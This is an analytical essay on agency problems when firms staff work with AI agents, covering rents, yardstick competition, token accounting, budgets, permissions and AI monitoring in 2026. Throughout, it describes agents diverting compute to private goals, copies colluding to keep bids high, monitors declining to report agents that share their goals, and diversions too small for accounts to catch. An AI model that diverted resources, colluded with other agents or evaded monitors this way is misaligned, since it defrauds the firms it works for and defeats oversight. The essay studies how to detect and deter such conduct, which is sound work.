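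### Whether agency rents stay small

Economists have also disagreed about how much AI agents could gain from hidden behaviour in general. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which people eventually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as reported profits, and in some cases learn to seek influence. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this would require far larger agency problems than economists have found.

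Hanson expects agency rents to grow roughly in proportion to the work that agents do. If people get twice as much done through agents, they lose about twice as much to agency problems, so they still come out ahead. He also denies that the literature on agency problems shows that smarter agents are worse. The models in that literature usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, yet the rents are typically modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off, and suspects they would leave the child better off.

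Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, whose LessWrong post suggested treating compute as a wage, examined the same literature and thought it was much less informative about AI. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't need unusually large rents, since ordinary rents could be enough if AI systems accumulated them and later used them to gain influence. Models of delegation measure what an agent gains from its job but don't cover how it uses those gains.

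Suppose people own capital worth 300 and neither add to it nor spend it. If AI agents keep rents of only 2 a year and invest them at 5%, they will own as much as people do after about 44 years. Hanson recognizes that AIs could save what they earn and eventually control most capital, but treats this as a separate, well-known concern. The calculation assumes that the agents can own and keep assets, which the wholesaler's invoice agent can't.

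Carlier and Davidson also objected that most models assume the principal understands the situation perfectly, including everything the agent could do. After extensive searching, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The models also tend to assume that somebody can enforce contracts, and small changes in their assumptions can change the results a great deal. Hanson replied that people could make such complaints about any theory, and that those who think AI is radically different should have to show it.

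Hanson seems right that intelligence alone doesn't determine the rent. In the month-end example, the bonus has to equal the private benefit divided by how much careful work raises the chance of a clean close. A smarter agent could raise the rent by finding a more valuable use for spare capacity, or by making careless work harder to recognize. If it learned to make 57% of its careless closes look clean instead of 33%, while careful work still produced a clean close 67% of the time, the necessary bonus would rise from $90 to $300, and the average payment from $60 to $200. A better checker could lower the bonus. The child king's position likewise depends on whether other capable adults can check his advisers' work for him.

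Competition between agents may not remove these rents, even though a firm can copy an AI agent cheaply. If another agent with the same private benefit offered to do the month-end close for a $50 bonus instead of $90, the firm should refuse, because at that price the agent would gain more from careless work than from careful work. An agent with a weaker private goal could accept less and still work carefully, but every agent would have a reason to claim that its private goal was weak. A human applicant could sometimes get around this problem by posting a bond, to be forfeited if he did badly, but an AI agent with no assets could not.

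Economists have since begun to model principals who don't know what kind of AI they have. *Friend or Foe* (2025) examines how much discretion and information to give an AI that may or may not share its designer's aims. More information lets a well-aligned AI give better advice but also lets a misaligned one do more harm. In the paper's example, the designer wants to know who needs a medical treatment and lets the AI study a yes-or-no characteristic that splits the population 40% to 60%. The designer can check the AI's report against established data, but a misaligned AI still has some room to mislead.

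## What to monitor in an organization staffed by AI agents

Many checks on employees look for signs of idleness, such as empty chairs and gaps in timesheets. A firm that monitored AI agents the same way might measure utilization, the share of capacity that each agent uses. Agent E, which found work unpleasant, would score only 45%, because it left 110 of its 200 units of capacity idle. Agent O would score 100%, although it diverted 20 of its 200 units to a private use.

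High utilization is therefore no evidence that an agent is working for the firm, so the finance director needs to know what the agent used the capacity for. The fourth premise of the argument for diversion is that she can't see every use, which is surely right for an agent that uses ten million tokens a night. But some uses are much easier to see than others, and she can choose which ones to look at.

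### Slack that a check of the output can't find

Suppose the director grants the invoice agent 100 units of capacity a night, each worth 100,000 tokens, for a job that needs 70. The agent checks every line, reports every overcharge and uses the other 30 units for its own purposes. Inspecting the ledger won't reveal this, because the ledger is correct, but the firm is buying 43% more capacity than the job requires.

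A bonus for a clean close doesn't help here, since the agent already delivers one. The director doesn't know that the job takes only 70 units, and she can't learn this from the agent's past use, because the agent used 100 every night. If she set each night's budget by the previous night's use, an agent that finished the job with 70 units would get 30 fewer the next night, so it would have a reason to keep using 100.

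She could ask for a bid from an agent built on a different model, with unrelated goals. Suppose it offers to do the job for 72 units. If it can, the first agent has had at least 28 units of slack. But an agent that plans to skip lines might also bid low, so she should have the second agent process one night's invoices alongside the first and have a clerk check a sample of both. The trial uses 72 units. If it shows that 28 units a night were unnecessary, the savings make up for the trial in three nights, not counting the clerk's time.

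This kind of competition works because the agents have different goals. If the first agent insists on 100 units, it loses the job and has nothing to put toward its goal. Bidding 71 would at least leave it one unit for that goal.

Suppose the second agent is a copy of the first, and both want capacity for the same goal. If both bid 100, one of them gets the job and the goal gets 30 units, but if either bids 72, the goal gets only 2. Neither has a reason to underbid the other, and they can work this out without communicating.

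The problem comes from the shared goal, not from the copying. Suppose each copy values a unit of capacity that the other diverts at 0.9 of a unit it diverts itself. If both bid 100 and the director tosses a coin, each can expect the equivalent of 15 + 0.9 × 15 = 28.5 units. If one bids 99 while the other still bids 100, it is sure of 29. The other copy can reason the same way, so bids will start to fall. Copies that bid against each other every night might still learn to keep their bids high, as human suppliers sometimes do, but a strong preference for their own runs makes this harder.

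It is unclear how much real agents share goals across runs. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents ruined their own chances in order to help others, which is at least a reason not to assume that separate runs are rivals.

### Yardsticks

Economists have studied a similar problem in regulated monopolies, which typically have little incentive to reduce their costs. If a regulator bases a firm's price on the firm's own costs, the regulator lowers the price when the firm becomes more efficient. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing the price on the costs of identical firms instead. A firm that cuts its own costs then keeps the saving, and in equilibrium every firm chooses the socially efficient level of cost reduction.

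The director could do something similar with several invoice agents. Each agent would get a budget equal to the average that the others used, and could openly keep whatever it saved for use in a closed environment. An agent that needs 70 units and has a budget of 100 would get the same 30 units whether it reported the saving or hid it, but reporting it would avoid the risk of getting caught. Once the other agents reported their savings too, its budget would fall to 70, leaving no slack.

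Copies of one model are in one respect ideal for this scheme, because they are nearly identical. If one copy uses 100 units and another uses 70 on similar invoices, the director can rule out a difference in ability. But Shleifer's firms each want their own profit. Copies that care about a shared goal would see that reporting 70 lowers the other copies' budgets, so they would all report 100. The director would then see the same agreement as if the job really needed 100.

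She could compare the agent with something less likely to share its goals, such as a model from another developer, an ordinary matching program, or a clerk who does a small sample by hand. Each is less comparable to the agent than a copy of it would be. The clerk uses no tokens, for instance, so the clerk's hours show which invoices are difficult but not how many tokens they should take.

Shleifer extended the scheme to firms with observable differences, and noted that Medicare, the US public health insurer, paid hospitals in a very similar way by sorting patients into diagnostic groups. The wholesaler could sort its invoices, allowing perhaps 4,000 tokens for a repeat order and 30,000 for one with a disputed surcharge. Somebody other than the agent should do the sorting, since the agent would gain by calling every invoice difficult. A yardstick also requires comparable work, so the wholesaler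 can infer very little about how many tokens the invoice agent needed from how many the bank reconciliation agent used last night.

### Accounting for capacity

A resource account sets what an agent used against what it delivered. For the invoice agent, one night's account might look like this:

| What the firm received | Tokens used | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 invoices matched | 5.2 million | 6,500 per invoice |
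| 26 contracts read for disputed charges | 1.3 million | 50,000 per contract |
| 40 messages to suppliers | 0.5 million | 12,500 per message |
| Nothing identifiable | 3.0 million | |
| Total | 10.0 million | |

The second-to-last row is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove diversion. The agent may have tried a matching method that didn't work, or reread the same contract forty times. The firm has lost the same three million tokens whether or not the agent diverted them, and the director can look for the cause without first deciding whether the agent has goals of its own.

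The account is only as reliable as its method of assigning tokens to work. If the software assigns all unexplained tokens to invoices, the suspicious row disappears and the rate rises to 10,250 tokens per invoice. The director would then notice a problem only if she knew that 6,500 was normal, so she still needs a yardstick. The measurements also have to come from outside the agent, as they did in ROME's case and in *RSIGym*.

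Money is easier to account for than tokens, because every payment has a recipient and firms already reconcile their bank accounts. Actions are easier to account for too, because messages have addresses and files have locations. This helps the director, since most private goals eventually require the agent to act. If an agent reasons about how to stay in service but doesn't send, save or change anything, its conclusions disappear when the run ends. The main exception is an agent that likes thinking about certain questions for their own sake, which uses up only the firm's tokens.

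*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much a record of actions could catch. In its scheme, a company that supplies AI agents promises that they will follow certain rules, and deposits money to compensate users if they don't. A program settles claims by checking records of the agent's tool calls, including each tool's name, the instructions the tool received and the result it reported. The rules can limit which suppliers an agent pays, who receives data, and how many times the agent repeats an action.

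Hua and colleagues tested the scheme on 709 runs in which agents had broken a rule, and the program found at least one violation in 63.6% of them. The figure rose to 79.8% when the agents' software also recorded details such as the user's permission in a fixed format. Among 298 runs without violations, the program raised false alarms in 6.7% with the original records and 7.4% with the fuller ones. One false alarm was for an email to the user's wife, whose address the user had given in ordinary prose.

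The method is probably worse at finding diversion than these averages suggest. About 60% of the runs with violations came from a test in which an attacker had tricked the agent into serving a specific purpose, such as sending money to the attacker, and the program caught 93% of those. In the other 282 runs, which involved customer service and office work, it caught 18% with the original records and 59% with the fuller ones. The labels for those 282 runs are also uncertain, because they came from a majority vote of three language models, which agreed with human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

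Even complete records of tool calls leave out some uses of capacity. Hua and colleagues explain that when an agent runs a command in a shell, a general-purpose tool for operating a computer, the record contains the command but not everything the command did. They add that a rule about permitted destinations could have flagged ROME's outside connection if ROME had used a tool that recorded the destination, but the rule would not have caught graphics processors running outside any tool call. To account for compute, a firm has to meter the processors themselves.

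Keeping the records in this scheme added under 20 milliseconds per tool call in the basic version and cost less than a cent per session. Most of the expense comes later, when somebody has to decide what the records mean.

### What tight budgets and narrow permissions cost

If the director suspects that the job needs about 70 units and cuts the budget to 72, the firm could lose money. Suppose the job needs 70 units on nine nights out of ten and 90 on the tenth, when a large batch of disputed charges comes in. At $1 a unit, the smaller budget saves $28 a night, or $280 over ten nights, but it leaves the agent 18 units short on the tenth. The firm loses more than it saves if each missing unit lets through more than about $15.60 in overcharges on average.

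This calculation also assumes that the agent stops its private use before it skimps on checking, which Agent O would not do. When its capacity fell from 100 units to 50, it did 45 fewer units of work and diverted only 5 fewer to private use. A tight budget works best on an agent that diverts only capacity its job doesn't need.

Budgets can also be too tight for exploration. An agent with no spare tokens can't try out a faster way of matching invoices. Su's experiment also suggests that a firm that gave every task the same small budget would lose most on the hardest work.

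A compromise is to set the budget near the ordinary need and let the agent draw on a reserve if it gives a reason. The director should then see about one request every ten nights. If she sees five in ten nights, either the invoices have changed or the agent has found another use for the tokens, and she can check the invoices to find out which.

Permissions limit what an agent can do with its capacity. A list of permitted uses is easier to write than a list of forbidden ones, because the director only has to know the job and doesn't have to guess what the agent might want. The invoice agent needs access to invoices, purchase orders, delivery notes and supplier contracts, but not to her mailbox.

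However, buyers sometimes agree to surcharges by email. If 24 of the night's 800 invoices depend on such an agreement and the agent has to ask a buyer about each one, answering takes the buyers two hours a day, at five minutes a question. The firm might prefer to give the agent a shared folder of surcharge agreements, which takes some work to maintain but doesn't expose the rest of the email.

Permissions should cover what the agent may do with a system as well as which systems it may use. Hua and colleagues discuss a case in which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a software repository that they were allowed to use for downloads. A list of permitted destinations would not have flagged this, since the repository was on it, but read-only access would have prevented it.

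Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about private tasks suggests restricting agents most where their work is hardest to measure. The invoice agent would then face stricter limits when judging disputed charges than when matching totals.

### Dividing the director's attention

The director also has a limited budget, namely the hours she can spend on monitoring. Gil and Mondria (2008), in *Managerial Attention Allocation in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to ask how a principal should divide such a budget between tasks. An agent works on two tasks, and the principal sees only a noisy measure of its effort on each. If she spends m units of monitoring on a task, the variance of that measure is

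σ² = 1/m^b

where b determines the returns to monitoring. Below 1, each further unit adds less precision than the one before, and above 1 it adds more. An example of the second kind would be a token log that makes no sense until the director has spent an hour learning to read it.

In the simplest version, where a unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal, the best commission for a task is

α = 1/(1 + r/m^b)

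where r is the agent's aversion to risk. The agent's effort on the task equals the commission. More monitoring makes the measure more reliable, which makes a higher commission worthwhile, which leads to more effort. With no monitoring, the commission and the effort are both zero. The table gives total effort on the two tasks when r is 1. (The numbers are an illustration of the formula.)

| Returns to monitoring | Units available | Split evenly | All on one task |
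|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (b = ½) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Rising (b = 2) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Rising (b = 2) | 4 | 1.60 | 0.94 |

A principal with very little time may do best to watch one task properly and leave the other alone, even if both are equally important. With more time, she should watch both. Gil and Mondria also find that, as long as returns to monitoring and effort aren't too high, she should give more attention to a more valuable task and less to one that is harder to monitor. If each task is worthless without the other, she should split her attention evenly. A month-end close is somewhat like that, because even with a perfect bank reconciliation, the ledger is unreliable if many of its invoices haven't been checked.

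The model assumes an effort cost and an agent that responds to pay, so it describes E better than O. Its conclusion about the unwatched task probably still applies to O, because a diverting agent that knew nobody reviewed the reminder letters would take its private tokens from the letters. Gil and Mondria acknowledge that no study has directly tested their predictions. The closest parallel they cite is in biotechnology, where firms that finance research worry that the researchers will spend the money on side projects. In a 2007 study, Josh Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier found that when a contract can't specify the research, it is best to give the financing firm an option to terminate.

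The director can choose what to review at random, so that no task is permanently unwatched. Suppose a careful review of one night's records takes four hours and has a 40% chance of revealing diversion. If she reviews one night in 20, she spends an average of 12 minutes a night, and the agent faces a 2% chance of detection each night it diverts. A 2% chance was just enough to deter the invoice agent in the earlier example, whose loss from having its access removed would be 50 times its gain from a night of diversion.

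An agent with less to lose would keep shirking anyway, for an average of 50 nights before it was caught. At 30 units a night, the firm would lose 1,500 units. The firm could tolerate that loss if the agent had used the units to write metaphors.

### Small diversions that do a lot of harm

The amount of capacity an agent diverts is a poor measure of the damage it does. Claude Opus 5's unauthorized requests in *RSIGym* cost $0.06. An agent might use only a few thousand tokens out of ten million to make an unauthorized payment or send a confidential file to the wrong person.

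This would not show up in any resource account. Suppose the amount the invoice agent needs for its assigned work varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 3 units, and the director knows the true average. A steady diversion of 1 unit a night would stand out by two standard errors after 36 nights. A diversion of 2,000 tokens (0.02 units) a night would take 90,000 nights, or about 246 years, to stand out as much.

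The firm therefore needs different ways to find large diversions and dangerous ones. Accounts and yardsticks can reveal a steady loss of compute. It makes more sense to check a payment or a message before it is sent, however few tokens it uses. By Gil and Mondria's reasoning, the director should also spend more of her own time on the payment system than on token use if payment mistakes cost more.

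### When there are too many agents to watch

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that the usual ways of monitoring employees will work on AI agents. Agency law already forbids agents to use their principal's property or confidential information for their own purposes, but someone has to notice the breach. Principals rarely catch every breach even when the agents are human, often because they hired the agents for skills they lack. AI agents may also work at superhuman speed and scale, act unpredictably, and do jobs that are hard to evaluate, such as running an online shop. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who identified the basic difficulty that people have to supervise systems designed to outperform them.

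Kolt also argues that problems with AI agents often come from incompetence rather than motivation, and that evidence of self-interest in current agents is limited but growing. This is another reason to begin with records of how agents used their capacity, since these show both what agents wasted and what they diverted to their own goals.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the internal platform that Anthropic uses most had about 30,000 AI agents running at once in August 2026, all of them working on research or engineering. They made more than a billion decisions that month. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each one would need over 300 years, working without a break.

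If 1% of those agents were diverting capacity, that would be 300 agents. The 1% is only illustrative, since nobody has shown that the true figure is above zero. A monitor with the detection and false-alarm rates that Hua and colleagues found with the fuller records would flag about 239 of the 300, along with about 2,198 of the other 29,700 agents. About nine in ten alarms would be false, and someone would have to sort them from the real ones.

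Other AI agents could do the sorting. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, because monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor, and people who trust the monitors may rely on AI agents more than they should. A monitor with goals of its own could use its capacity to pursue them instead of reading transcripts. If it shared a goal with the agents it monitored, it would also have a reason not to report them, just as copies with a shared goal have a reason not to underbid each other.

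These are possibilities, and some evidence counts against them. In *RSIGym*, an AI monitor reported Opus 5's requests. A monitor's job is to read records and raise alarms, so it needs far fewer permissions than an accounts agent and has fewer ways to use diverted capacity. The firm can also test the monitor on cases where a person already knows the answer, although this works only for kinds of misconduct that somebody has thought of.

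Monitoring identifies problems but, as Kolt points out, doesn't penalize or prevent them. The firm still has to cut the agent's budget, withdraw its permissions or replace it. More verification isn't always better, because owners in Pinter's model don't necessarily buy too little of it.

### What laboratories and auditors monitor in late 2026

Anthropic combines automatic screening with a small amount of human review. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action by the agents on Anthropic's platform before it happens, usually within seconds, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or around 21,000 per billion. A second system analyses activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. If there were 300 diverting agents and the automated systems ranked them perfectly,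 human reviewers would need six weeks to look at each of them once.

The low blocking rate could mean that agents very rarely attempt anything they shouldn't, or that the monitor detects only some of what they attempt. Telling these apart requires knowing how many harmful actions the monitor let through.

Anthropic also published a rough account of how it used its compute. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. The company called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) describes the same compute as going to "safety monitoring", which would be a narrower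 category. The account sorts compute by the purpose of the research and doesn't measure how much of that compute the agents used for something else.

Soni also writes that OpenAI has promised to report regularly on unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its models. These reports can cover only what OpenAI finds, so they will miss the private uses that are hardest to notice.

According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with this automation and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the sample size and wording of a staff survey, and the way Anthropic presented its evidence. An auditor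 of agent monitoring, which the review didn't cover, could run into the same difficulty if it saw only the company's summaries.

Outside evaluators' access may improve. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its employees have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies and third parties could track, including how research spending divides between capital and labour, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions or oversight. An embedded evaluator could also take a random sample of agent runs and work out how much of the compute in each went to the assigned task. The results would provide some of the data on diverted capacity that Pinter needs to estimate his model.
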